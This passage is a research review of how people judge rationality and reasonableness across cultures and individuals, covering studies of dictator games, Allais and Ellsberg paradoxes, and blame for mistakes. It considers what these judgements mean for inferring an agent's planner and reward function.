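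In another study, 464 people acted as hiring managers. Some candidates followed fixed rules, while others adapted to the details of each case. The odds of choosing the adaptable candidate were 5.5 times as high when participants were told to hire somebody reasonable as when they were told to hire somebody rational. But the candidates differed in their aims as well as their methods. The rule-following lawyer wanted to win the case and protect the company's money, whereas the adaptable one also wanted to do what was socially responsible. The result therefore can't show whether participants were responding to what the lawyers wanted or how they planned.

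The classification task separates the two better, because nobody in it gains or loses anything. Each trial showed an object and two groups of similar objects. Every member of one group shared a feature with the object, such as a curved line at one corner. The other group resembled the object more closely overall, but no feature was common to all its members. Participants said which group a rational person and a reasonable person would each choose.

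The 411 North Americans expected a reasonable person to go by overall similarity slightly more often than a rational person would. The difference was only 0.12 standard deviations, and their answers for a rational person were split almost evenly between the two methods. The researchers had also explained both methods beforehand, so participants might have guessed that each word was supposed to go with one of them. Grossmann and colleagues point out that weighing all the features, as the reasonable person does, may be closer to sound Bayesian reasoning than relying on a single one. This makes it harder to equate rationality in the everyday sense with rationality in the statistician's sense.

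### The Chinese results

The Chinese participants did all three tasks. On average, they expected a reasonable person to give 46 out of 100 units of money and a rational person to give 29, and said they would give 35 themselves. In the classification task, they distinguished the two standards more sharply than the North Americans did, by 0.27 standard deviations. They expected a rational person to follow the single feature, and a reasonable person to go by overall similarity, more often than chance would explain.

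The participants most often described a rational person as "calm" and a reasonable person as "kind". The translation may again partly explain this. The Chinese expression used for "reasonable", *tongqing dali*, suggests somebody who understands feelings as well as arguments, so we would expect people to think of kindness. The participants were young, with an average age of 27, and had at least a high-school education. The results are good evidence that many educated Mandarin speakers recognise two standards, but they don't show that the Chinese and English words mean the same thing.

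A player who wanted only money would give nothing, rather than 29 units. A researcher who took "rational" in these answers to mean "maximises the player's own money" would misread what most of the participants had in mind.

### Credit for thinking slowly

People also judge reasoning by how somebody arrives at an answer. De Neys and Raoelison (2025) report 13 studies of this in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*. Participants read short descriptions of people solving difficult problems either by quick intuition or by long reflection, and rated how well each person reasons. Some descriptions also gave the person's past accuracy.

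Participants rated the slow thinkers higher, even when the fast thinkers were equally accurate. The preference shrank when they knew how accurate each person was, but it persisted even when both had scored exactly 95 per cent. French and Indian participants showed it too, although two more countries are weak evidence that it is universal. A study of decision strategies in twelve countries offers a broader test. In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on who would solve a problem. About 77 per cent backed the accurate slow thinker and 22 per cent the accurate fast one. That study described both only as having "very high" accuracy, so some participants may have assumed that the slow thinker was more accurate.

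People don't seem to need much reflection to prefer slow thinkers. De Neys and Raoelison gave some participants only 12 or 6 seconds to read and rate a description. In the hardest version, participants had 5.5 seconds and had to remember a pattern of crosses at the same time. They still preferred slow thinkers. When they knew nothing about the thinkers' accuracy, they rated slow thinkers 1.9 points higher on the 11-point scale under pressure, and 2.8 points higher once they could take their time.

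Two early language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, gave much the same ratings as people, on average within 0.62 and 0.44 points of them respectively. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) found that models, like people, judge negligence more by social conformity than by weighing costs against benefits. Models could therefore be a cheap substitute for human judges, but the choice of model could favour some people's standards over others'. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models with 500 people on legal questions of reasonableness. The models' answers often fell within the human range, but they were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

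These ratings are a problematic measure of planners. If two people want the same things and give the same answers, and time is worth anything to them, the faster one has the lower regret, yet judges would rate her as the worse reasoner. The judges might be right if they expect her to do worse on new problems, but then they are making a forecast, and a researcher can't conclude from it that today's answer was a mistake. Judges may also rate a good decision lower because it happened to turn out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias.

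De Neys and Raoelison limit their claim to difficult reasoning problems. They doubt that people would admire slow deliberation over 5 + 5, or in reply to a partner who asks "Do you love me?"

### What the label "irrational" leaves open

At least two decompositions fit Leila's $5 gift. In one, she wants money and her planner makes her give half of it away, which gives a regret of $5. In the other, she wants a fair division and her planner works perfectly. The same judge could sincerely call the gift both irrational and reasonable, since the two words express different standards, even though "irrational" seems to support the first decomposition and "reasonable" the second.

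The word a researcher chooses for a questionnaire could therefore change what an assistant does, even if the judges all have the same information about Leila. If the researcher asks whether gifts like hers are rational and treats every "no" as a planning error, the assistant will learn to keep her money for her. If the researcher asks instead whether the gifts are reasonable, it will learn to share the money.

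"Reasonable" also gives the researcher less information, even when its meaning is clear. If several actions can be reasonable in the same situation, $4, $5 and $6 might all qualify, and a judge's approval of one doesn't show that Leila would have been wrong to choose another.

Some judges may be assessing what a person wants rather than how well they plan. *The practical other* states philosophers' requirement of *instrumental rationality* roughly as follows: if you want to bring something about, you ought to take the action you believe is the most effective way to do it. It objects that people ordinarily think an action makes sense because of what makes it desirable, such as being fun or relieving someone's distress. A judge who thinks this way may call Leila unreasonable for keeping all $10 while granting that she got what she wanted. The judge is then criticising her reward function, so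 the judgement is not evidence of an error in her planner.

### Do the two words just describe different wants?

An economist might say that none of this requires two standards of rationality. A "rational" person is someone who pursues her own gain, a "reasonable" person is someone who also values fairness, and both of them may plan perfectly. Grossmann and colleagues accept that utility functions can include a concern for fairness. In a simple version, Leila gives away g dollars, up to half of her $10, and each dollar by which she ends up ahead of the stranger costs her β in satisfaction:

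U(g) = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

If β is less than ½, U falls as g rises, so she should keep everything. If β is more than ½, U rises with g, so she should split the money evenly. The same planner, "choose the g with the highest U", produces both selfish and fair behaviour, which suits the single human planner model very well.

The reply is plausible for simple splitting games, but it doesn't make the judges' labels any clearer. A judge who calls Leila's gift irrational is assuming that β is low, and β is part of what the researcher wants to learn. The researcher would have to know what Leila wants before using the label to find that out.

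Some experimental results are also hard to explain by a fixed taste for fairness. *Do the right thing* describes a game in which players choose between an equal division and one that produces more in total. Whichever option the experimenters labelled as morally right, the players who chose it were more generous in a separate Dictator Game than those who chose the other. Standard models in which people value equality or total welfare can't explain why changing the label reversed which group was more generous. A reward for doing what one believes is right could explain it, but that reward function would have to depend on the experimenters' wording as well as the money.

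The reply is weakest when nobody's interests are at stake. If "rational" and "reasonable" differed only in how much a person cares about others, participants should have expected a rational person and a reasonable person to sort shapes the same way. They didn't, although the difference was small in North America. They also expected a rational person to search for the best option and a reasonable one to stop at a good enough option, which is a difference in planning. An economist could still add a reward for sorting by a single feature or for stopping early, but with enough such additions the explanation would become as empty as the greedy account of Nora.

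Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by asking narrower questions. "If Leila wanted only money, was giving away $5 a mistake?" has an obvious answer, but that answer doesn't show whether she wanted only money. "Did Leila do what she wanted?" is closer to what researchers need to know for a planner model, but the judge has to guess at Leila's reward function to answer it.

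## How much do judgements of rationality differ between cultures?

Researchers have rarely asked people in several countries whether somebody's action was rational. They have instead compared how people explain other people's actions, which ways of making decisions they consider wise, and how harshly they judge someone who causes harm by mistake. These comparisons give only indirect evidence on whether people from different cultures would divide behaviour between planner and reward function in the same way.

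### Explaining a neighbour's help

Armstrong and Mindermann support their claim that judgements vary between cultures with three works: an experiment by the psychologist Joan Miller (1984), a review by Richard Nisbett and three other psychologists (2001), and an article by the archaeologist Joanna Brück (1999).

The Goethe-Institut describes a study in which Miller compared Protestants in Chicago with Hindus in Mysore. When explaining another person's behaviour, the Americans mostly mentioned traits such as recklessness or kindness, while the Hindus mostly mentioned roles, obligations and circumstances. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, shows a wider gap among adults than among children. This is what we would expect if people learn their way of explaining behaviour as they grow up. Miller attributed the gap to different ideas of what a person is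 rather than to differences in experience or information.

Suppose Marcos, a farmer, leaves his own field unfinished to help his neighbour Carlos plant before the rains, knowing his own harvest will suffer. One judge says he helped because he is kind, and another says he helped because a neighbour has to. Both may think he acted sensibly, so Miller's result doesn't show a disagreement about rationality. But the difference between their explanations could still affect what a system infers about Marcos's reward function. If Marcos cares about Carlos's harvest, an assistant should look for more ways to help Carlos. If he was only meeting an obligation, the assistant could hire a labourer for Carlos and save Marcos's harvest too.

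Miller's categories also don't match the division between planner and reward function. Kindness and recklessness both count as traits, but kindness belongs in the reward function and recklessness could belong in the planner. An American who says "he was reckless" and an Indian who says "he was in a hurry" may disagree about whether the man made an error, but so may two people who both mention traits.

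Later work found similar differences with other materials. *Culture and Cause* found that American and Chinese students differed in how they saw the causes of social events but not of physical ones. In explaining the same crimes, English-language newspapers put more weight on the criminal's character, and Chinese-language newspapers put more on the situation. Still, Bender and Beller say that culture's role in how people think about causes is poorly understood and that researchers have studied it "astonishingly rarely".

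*Ritual and Rationality* (Brück, 1999) is more directly about rationality, but it is a conceptual argument, not a survey. Brück argues that archaeologists identify ritual mainly by its failure to meet modern Western criteria for practical action. In a hypothetical case, archaeologists find an unbroken pot of grain buried under a doorway and call the burial a ritual because they can see no use in burying good grain. If the family believed that the grain would keep the house standing, burying it was as practical to them as laying the foundations. An archaeologist might call the burial a planning error, while the family's neighbours would have seen no error. A judge's own beliefs about causes can therefore affect the verdict, but the example can't show how often archaeologists and neighbours would disagree, because nobody can ask the neighbours.

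### Analytic and holistic thinking

Nisbett and his co-authors proposed a much broader difference. They described Westerners as *analytic*, meaning that they attend to an object apart from its surroundings, sort things by rules and rely on formal logic. They described East Asians as *holistic*, meaning that they attend to the whole scene, group things by relationships and tolerate apparent contradictions. Most of the experiments they reviewed measured how people perceive or reason, not how they judge someone else's reasoning. In one, Japanese participants who watched an underwater scene made about 70 per cent more statements about the background than Americans did.

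A few of the experiments bear more directly on standards of rationality. In one, Chinese and American participants read short research reports about whether to release older prisoners from overcrowded prisons. According to one report, older prisoners were more often violent offenders and should stay in prison. According to the other, they were less likely to commit new crimes and should be released first. Both nationalities found the same report more plausible. But Americans who read both reports were more confident in the more plausible one than Americans who read only that one, while Chinese participants who read both rated them equally plausible. Nisbett and his co-authors thought both reactions questionable, because contrary evidence shouldn't make a claim more convincing, and a weak claim shouldn't become more plausible when it is contradicted.

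This experiment shows that people in the two countries reasoned differently, but not that they would defend different standards. A Chinese participant might well have agreed that she had given the weaker report too much credit. Korean and American students did equally well on logic problems with abstract content, but the Koreans were more inclined to reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions. The best evidence of different standards comes from graduate students in the natural sciences, who chose between two arguments for the same conclusion. Americans preferred the one that appealed to logical contradiction, and Chinese students preferred the one that reconciled different points of view. Even so, the students may not have thought the argument they rejected was irrational.

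In another experiment, Koreans and Americans read about a kind, religious student who was late to give a sermon when he passed a man asking for help. Both groups put the chance that he would stop at about 80 per cent. Others from each country learned that he hadn't stopped and had to say what chance they would have given beforehand. Americans still said about 80 per cent, but Koreans said about 50. A judge who comes to see a result as foreseeable may blame the planner for not foreseeing it. Korean and American judges who know the outcome could therefore answer the same question about an error differently.

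Nisbett and his co-authors reported large differences, often of two or three to one, mostly among university students. More recent work casts doubt on the general theory. In a preregistered study, *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025) gave 993 students three perceptual tasks, such as picking out small figures within larger ones or recognising the larger pattern. Results differed between countries, but not in the way the theory predicts. The Filipino students' results closely resembled the Slovaks', according to the University of the Philippines' summary of the research, *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026).

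This study differed from the earlier experiments in both its countries and its tasks. The eleven countries included Taiwan but not the United States, mainland China, Japan or South Korea, where most of the original participants came from. The tasks tested perception, so the result isn't direct evidence about how people judge contradictory reports or seminarians who are running late. But the theory treats all of these habits as parts of one system of thought. Lacko (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, found that several common measures of the two styles did not fit the theory's structure either. If people with one of these habits don't tend to have the others, researchers can't use a perception test, such as the one with fish, to predict how someone will judge an argument.

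People may also share a standard of rationality that they don't follow. In the classification experiments that Nisbett and his co-authors reviewed, most East Asians grouped objects by overall resemblance, while most European Americans grouped them by a rule. Yet the Chinese participants in the later study of "rational" and "reasonable" people expected a rational person to use the rule.

### How to decide, in twelve countries

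Marcos's choice is one of six everyday dilemmas in a much larger study, *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025). In another, José can buy his family either an orchard or a herd of animals. The study surveyed 3,517 adults in 12 countries and 13 languages. Participants read about four ways the character could decide: by gut feeling, by reasoning alone, on friends' advice, or on the most common advice from a crowd of strangers. They picked the strategy they would use, the one they considered wisest, and the one they thought most people from their cultural background would use.

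These are the lowest and highest shares for each strategy among the samples in the first stage of the study:

| Strategy | Would use it | Considered it wisest |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 37–60% | 36–61% |
| Gut feeling | 23–40% | 15–36% |
| Friends' advice | 9–22% | 9–19% |
| Strangers' advice | 2–12% | 3–16% |

Participants in most samples considered reasoning alone the wisest strategy, which fits the preference for slow thinkers that De Neys and Raoelison found in France and India. But the first version of the questions made advice look unattractive by describing a character who would follow her friends' advice even if it went against her own reasoning and feelings, which few people anywhere would want to do. In a later stage without those words, the researchers estimated that participants chose one of the two self-reliant strategies, reasoning or gut feeling, as the wisest about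 74 per cent of the time.

The researchers also interviewed 73 Shipibo people in Peru and 45 Shiwiar people in Ecuador, who live in Indigenous farming communities in the Amazon. The interviews covered only two stories, with an anonymous public board in place of the internet. About 71 per cent of the answers about wisdom favoured self-reliance.

People expected others to be less self-reliant than they were themselves. In the first stage, they thought their compatriots would seek advice from friends roughly as often as they would use intuition or deliberation. Among those who expected others to seek advice, about 70 per cent preferred to decide on their own, although the figure was 53 per cent in Germany and 42 per cent in China. A researcher who asked a few informants how people in their country decide would hear about more advice-seeking than people there report for themselves.

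A judge may think it wise to consult a friend but rational to work things out alone, so judgements of wisdom may differ from judgements of rationality. Grossmann and colleagues ran a supplementary study in which participants rated how wise, rational and culturally acceptable strategies were. The participants came from different ethnic groups in North America, so the study can't show whether people in different countries agree about what is rational.

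### What three per cent means

To compare variation between cultures with variation between individuals, Grossmann and colleagues statistically modelled whether people would take advice, from friends or strangers, or decide for themselves. Differences between samples accounted for 3 per cent of the variance in these preferences, differences between scenarios for 8 per cent, and differences between individuals in the same sample for 20 per cent. More than two thirds of the variance remained unexplained.

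The percentages describe an underlying inclination to take advice, estimated from people's choices using the model. The estimates imply that an average person in an average sample, facing an average scenario, would take advice about 19 per cent of the time. The last two columns below show how that figure changes when the sample, the scenario or the individual is one standard deviation less or more favourable to advice, with the other two held at average.

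| Source of difference | Share of variance | Chance of taking advice, less favourable | Chance of taking advice, more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3% | 13% | 27% |
| Scenario | 8% | 12% | 30% |
| Individual | 20% | 8% | 38% |

So someone's country is a poor predictor of whether they would take advice. To capture the range of views on this question, researchers should recruit many people in each country before adding more countries.

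The figures show what people would do themselves, not what they consider wise, so they don't measure how far cultures agree about rationality. The model also groups gut feeling with reasoning because both are self-reliant. It therefore ignores differences like the one in the first stage, where 40 per cent of Canadians but only 23 per cent of Chinese participants preferred gut feeling. For a planner model, whether a judge trusts intuition could matter more than whether she asks her friends.

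The model also gives each sample a single overall level of interest in advice. If Moroccans wanted advice about money and Slovaks wanted it about travel, their averages could match, and the disagreement would be part of the unexplained remainder. People who agree on how to decide may also reach different decisions. Two judges could both tell Marcos to think it over alone but disagree about whether he should have helped Carlos.

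The 3 per cent figure is uncertain because the samples were not nationally representative. The average age was 20 in the first Canadian sample and nearly 40 in the German one, so some of the difference between samples may come from age or education. Broader samples of each country might show more or less difference.

Samples whose members described themselves as more dependent on others were more open to advice, though none of these samples preferred advice overall. When the researchers added six average characteristics of each sample to the model, including this self-described dependence, the variance between samples fell from 0.20 to 0.04. With only 16 samples, six averages can explain a good deal of the variance by chance.

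Grossmann and colleagues suggest that people may choose self-reliance for different reasons. Someone who values independence may want to show that she is competent, while someone in a close-knit community may not want to burden her friends or owe them a favour. They didn't test this, but if it is right, modelling two people who give the same answer could still require different reward functions.

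### Blame for an honest mistake

To judge whether an action was sensible, we have to consider what the person believed. Suppose a man puts insecticide in the local water supply, thinking it is safe. His belief is false, but his action makes sense given that belief. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, review research on how much such beliefs and intentions count when people assign blame.

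The largest experiment they discuss, by Barrett and colleagues (2016), used this story and others in ten societies. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused someone who had poisoned the water, taken a bag or punched a man because of a reasonable mistake. People in most of the other societies did not, and in some they judged the mistaken poisoner or attacker nearly or exactly as harshly as one who knew what he was doing.

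But people can blame someone without judging him irrational. A villager may accept that the man acted sensibly on what he knew and still want him punished, because she thinks people need to be careful with water. To use her answer in a planner model, a researcher would have to ask separately whether she thinks he made an error.

A study in Fiji compared Indigenous iTaukei people on Yasawa Island with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. The iTaukei judged accidental harm more severely than the other two groups, but they also changed their judgements more when the experimenters prompted participants to focus on thoughts instead of actions. They evidently can consider the thoughts of the person who caused the harm, though they may not usually do so in such cases.

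Curtin and colleagues (2020) examined historical descriptions of 146 societies, found enough information about liability for 38, and classified 16 of those as having some rule of *strict liability*, under which someone pays for harm whether or not they meant it. Barrett and Saxe object that such a rule usually covers only a few offences. Many people in Madagascar believe that incest brings disaster on everyone even if the couple didn't know they were related, but the same people distinguish between a neighbour who broke a bucket by accident and one who did it deliberately. Americans also largely ignore intentions when they judge speeding, and their law holds the owner of a wild animal responsible for any injury it causes.

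Barrett and Saxe conclude that societies don't differ in how much they care about mental states overall. People everywhere consider them in some situations and ignore them in others, in broadly similar patterns. Intentions tend to matter more when people judge theft than when they judge eating taboo food, and more when they want to express outrage than to restore peace. In the ten-society experiment, every society treated self-defence and necessity as excuses.

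Their statistical argument counts against ranking cultures on a single scale of concern for other minds, but not against cultural disagreement in general. In that experiment, the importance of intentions varied about as much between societies as between offences. How severely people judged each offence relative to the others varied about twice as much between societies. Barrett and Saxe take this as evidence that context matters. But if one society considers poisoning a well far worse than theft and another considers them similar, that is also a difference between cultures.

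### Where people say that minds are unknowable

Lillard's *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior* examines whether European and American ideas about the mind are universal. The most striking evidence that they are not comes from parts of Melanesia and Micronesia, where people tell anthropologists that nobody can, or should, say what another person is thinking. Among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, the anthropologist Alan Rumsey found that people in legal disputes almost never attributed a specific thought to anyone else, and they said only God could know a person's reasons.

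Barrett and Saxe, following Rumsey, read the claim that minds are unknowable as a warning not to trust what people say about their own reasons. Taken literally, the claim would leave a Ku Waru judge unable to say whether Marcos acted rationally, since she couldn't know what he wanted or believed. But while Ku Waru parents and children talk less about particular beliefs and desires than North American families do, they talk much more about lying and deceit, and worrying about deceit requires thinking about what is in other people's minds.

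That warning matters for any method that uses people's own reports, such as the gym members' forecasts. A judge who habitually doubts such reports would give them less weight than one who trusts them, and so might infer a different planner from the same survey. The two judges could have the same idea of good planning and disagree only about which evidence to trust.

Refusals to guess also create a practical problem for surveys. If many people in one community decline to say whether Marcos did what he wanted, a researcher who excludes them is left with the few who were willing to speculate.

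### A shared core or different standards?

These results could mean that judges share a standard and apply it to different circumstances, or that they hold different standards.

Barrett and Saxe's discussion of the poisoned water illustrates the first possibility. Where water is scarce, people may think that putting any substance in a shared supply is dangerous, and that a man who does it without checking is careless. Someone in Los Angeles might agree if she had to depend on that supply. On this reading, both judges would excuse reasonable mistakes and differ only over which mistakes are reasonable. The broad agreement across twelve countries also fits, as does the finding that Pakistani and Chinese participants distinguished rational from reasonable behaviour much as North Americans did.

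But a shared standard can be so vague that no survey could show that standards differ, because every disagreement about a particular act would count as a different view of what is "reasonable". To test the claim, researchers would have to give judges the same information about the danger, check that they believed it, and see whether they still disagreed about the man's error. They could also show people from each culture the other culture's answer and ask whether it was a mistake. The experiments described here did not include either test.

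The evidence for different standards is also weaker than it first appears. Much of it shows that people notice different things or explain behaviour in different terms, but they could still agree about what good planning is. In the prisoner experiment, everyone got the same reports, but only their conclusions were measured, so the results don't show what they thought they ought to conclude. For now, it seems more likely that judges in different cultures agree on broad principles, such as thinking before acting, and disagree about many particular cases.

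A planner model needs verdicts on particular cases, however, so agreement on principles is not enough. If cultures differed along one scale, from analytic to holistic, a program could describe a judge's culture with a single number, but if they differ case by case, it needs separate information about wells, taboo foods and neighbours' fields. The evidence against a simple East–West divide therefore gives some support to Armstrong and Mindermann, whose argument from contingency requires many separate disagreements. The patterns that societies share would reduce the information needed, but these studies cover too few situations to show by how much. The ten-society experiment compared intentional and accidental acts in only four kinds of offence, and the twelve-country study used six dilemmas.

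## How much do people in the same culture disagree about what is rational?

In the twelve-country study, differences between individuals in the same sample accounted for 20 per cent of the variance in people's inclination to take advice, far more than differences between samples. But two people can differ over whether to ask a friend for advice and still agree about what counts as a mistake. Decision theorists test this agreement more directly by looking for choices in which many people break a rule of rational choice, explaining the rule to them, and seeing whether they stand by their choice.

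### Savage breaks his own axiom

In May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage attended a symposium on risk in Paris. During a lunch break, Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices between gambles, and Savage's answers violated an axiom of the theory he had come to present (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

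The prizes in Allais's problem, as set out in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022), are 100 million and 500 million. Savage had to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Suppose that a draw from 100 tickets settles each gamble:

| Tickets | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ticket | 100 million | Nothing | 100 million | Nothing |
| 10 tickets | 100 million | 500 million | 100 million | 500 million |
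| 89 tickets | 100 million | 100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Savage preferred A to B and D to C, as many people do. On the first eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The other 89 tickets pay 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever gamble he takes. According to Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a result you will get whatever you choose should not affect your choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, applies the same reasoning to a version with smaller prizes, where removing an 89 per cent chance that both gambles share should not change anyone's preference.

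Let u be the value Savage places on a sum in millions, with u(0) = 0, and suppose his planner weights each value by its probability and picks the gamble with the higher total. His choices then require:

A over B: u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500)

D over C: 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100)

No values satisfy both lines. A researcher can either attribute an error to Savage's planner or add something besides money to his reward function. Suppose that 100 million is worth 10 to him and 500 million is worth 12. The expected values are then 10 for A, 10.1 for B, 1.1 for C and 1.2 for D, so choosing A was a small mistake, with a regret of 0.1. But he might also feel terrible if he turned down a guaranteed fortune and drew the one losing ticket. If that feeling is worth −20, B falls to 9.9, and his choices of A and D are both correct.

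Savage attributed his first answers to a mistake in his planner, though he corrected the other choice, the one between C and D. After thinking about the two problems in a different way, he came to prefer C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He admitted that his first answers still attracted him. Allais thought a rational person could keep them.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) presented problems in which many people break the same principle for a different reason. He started from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks, which have known odds, and uncertainties, which don't. In one problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can bet on red or on black to win $100. Then you choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". Many people choose red the first time and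 "black or yellow" the second.

A yellow ball loses both bets in the first choice and wins both in the second, so under the sure-thing principle it shouldn't affect either choice. If b is the probability of drawing black, preferring red to black implies that b is less than ⅓. But "black or yellow" has a ⅔ chance of winning and "red or yellow" has a chance of 1 − b, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that b is more than ⅓. People who make these choices seem to be avoiding unknown odds, while people who make Allais's choices seem to want certainty, so a judge could accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

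### Arguing with the choosers

MacCrimmon (1968) tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. According to Mongin (2019), he gave 38 business people a version of Allais's problem and then showed them two written answers, supposedly from earlier participants. One contained choices that obeyed the axiom and an argument for the axiom, and the other contained Allais's choices and an argument for the value of certainty. The business people wrote down which answer they preferred and why, and MacCrimmon later interviewed them in person.

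During the interviews, participants moved towards the axiom. But MacCrimmon didn't report how many made final choices that matched the reasons they accepted, and an interviewer who thinks he is only clarifying a rule may be persuading people to accept it. MacCrimmon's version of the problem also specified which events led to which prizes, and Mongin thinks this changed which axiom was being tested.

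In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky dealt with the interview problem by replacing the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 participants first chose between hypothetical gambles. Those who had obeyed the axiom then read a defence of Allais's choices, and those who had broken it read a defence of the axiom. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 made Allais's choices.

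Slovic and Tversky then asked 39 other people to rate the same arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices that followed clearly favoured Savage. Mongin reports that Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile their two experiments and drew no overall conclusion. If a person's rating and choice conflict, a researcher has to decide which one counts as her judgement.

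Other experiments from the 1970s were also inconclusive. Moskowitz (1974) let participants discuss the arguments, and they moved towards the axiom, though a significant proportion kept Allais's choices. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) asked 19 people to rate general rules from 0 to 10. Ten of them always obeyed the axiom in problems like Allais's, yet on average those ten rated the rule of preferring certainty higher than the axiom.

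These samples were small, and the early gambles were hypothetical. Economists in Germany have since repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people playing for real money. Initially, 60 of them broke the axiom. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 changed their choices to obey it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument. In total, 65 people switched, but the number breaking the axiom rose only from 60 to 61.

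The two arguments did not work equally well, so the participants were not just doing whatever the experimenters suggested. At first, those who broke the axiom were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (the safer gamble, then the riskier one) and the reverse. After the arguments, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the reverse, which neither argument defends. The participants seem to have been responding to reasons, but they came no closer to agreeing on one standard.

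### Choosing the rule first

People might find a rule more convincing before they know they have broken it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked participants which rules they wanted to follow before giving them any gambles. They explained six axioms with coloured circles and offered to use each axiom to make choices for the participant. For example, a participant who accepted *transitivity* and then chose X over Y and Y over Z would receive X if her payment depended on the choice between X and Z.

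About 85 per cent of participants wanted an axiom to choose for them. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would pick Z over X in the same case. Only about 10 per cent wanted the opposites. The participants then chose between gambles, and those who had wanted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

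Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their choices conflicted with axioms they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do some of each, or leave the conflict alone. Participants changed their choices in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent, and left the conflict in place in just over a third. Of those who had wanted to follow the sure-thing principle but then broke it, only 34 per cent changed their choices, and 16 per cent gave up the principle.

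Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Another possible explanation is that participants just wanted to look consistent. But they could have done that by dropping the axiom, and they changed their choices more than three times as often. They also left many conflicts unresolved, which somebody keen to be consistent wouldn't do. On the other hand, participants lose very little by switching between two gambles of similar value, whereas giving up a principle may feel like admitting they were wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck also acknowledge that some people may like obeying logical principles even though their natural choices violate them.

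Some participants also seem to have been confused. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, 60 per cent of participants accepted all six axioms, but about a third of them also accepted at least one of the opposites. In a shorter online experiment, people who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. If the axiom's appeal became clear only on reflection, we might have expected those who did better on the test to change their choices more often.

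Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They also ran a new experiment with 451 people on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under this axiom, a diner who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pasta should still pick soup when the pasta runs out. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms in general. But for four of the six axioms, including the independence axiom that Allais's choices break, they found no evidence that people regard violations as mistakes. They did find such evidence for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

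People seem to share a standard for the simplest rules, but it is less clear whether they share one for the harder rules. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when somebody points it out. They might accept the sure-thing principle if they understood it. The German experiment counts somewhat against this explanation. Its participants read an argument about the gambles they had chosen, and 28 of the 60 who had broken the axiom still broke it afterwards, though they may not have understood the argument.

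More evidence may help, because *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a few experiments since 2010 on whether people break axioms by mistake or on purpose.

### Good searching and good luck

In all these experiments, people judged their own choices, so a researcher could always explain a disagreement by supposing that the people wanted different things. Kryven (2018), in *Attributed Intelligence*, avoided this problem by showing people an agent that searched mazes for a red circle. The viewers knew what the agent wanted and which parts of the maze it had seen, because the unseen parts were black. Kryven varied how well the agent searched and how lucky it was, and asked the viewers to rate its intelligence.

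A good plan can take longer than a bad one because of luck. Suppose a maze has two rooms, in opposite directions from the start. One is 2 steps away and the other is 8, and the circle is equally likely to be in either. An agent that tries the near room first needs 2 steps if the circle is there and 12 if it isn't, an average of 7. An agent that tries the far room first needs 8 or 18 steps, an average of 13. Trying the near room first is the better plan, but half the time the circle is in the far room, and the better plan takes 12 steps while the worse one takes 8.

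Most viewers rated the agents by how efficiently they had searched, but a minority rated them by how quickly they had found the circle. These viewers could call an agent intelligent for heading to the far room if it found the circle there. This may be outcome bias, but some of them may sincerely believe that intelligent agents are the ones that succeed.

Kryven also had people solve mazes themselves, and found that weaker planners were more likely to judge by outcome. They may have been unable to work out which room to try first and used the result instead. In that case, they might share the majority's standard and only need the maze explained to them. But the correlation would also appear if people who care mostly about results never learn to plan.

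A researcher using such ratings to build a planner model could keep only the judges who plan well. But she would then be choosing judges by how closely they resemble the planner she already thinks is best, which requires a normative assumption before she collects any ratings. Her judges would also be rating intelligence, which may not be quite what people mean by rationality.

### Seeing other people's mistakes

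People may also use different standards for themselves and for others. Psychologists call the tendency to notice bias more readily in other people than in oneself the *bias blind spot*. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) lists a questionnaire by Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) among the self-report measures of bias. Respondents say how prone they are to various biases and how prone the average person is. The difference between the two answers is their score, which is meant to measure how large each person's blind spot is.

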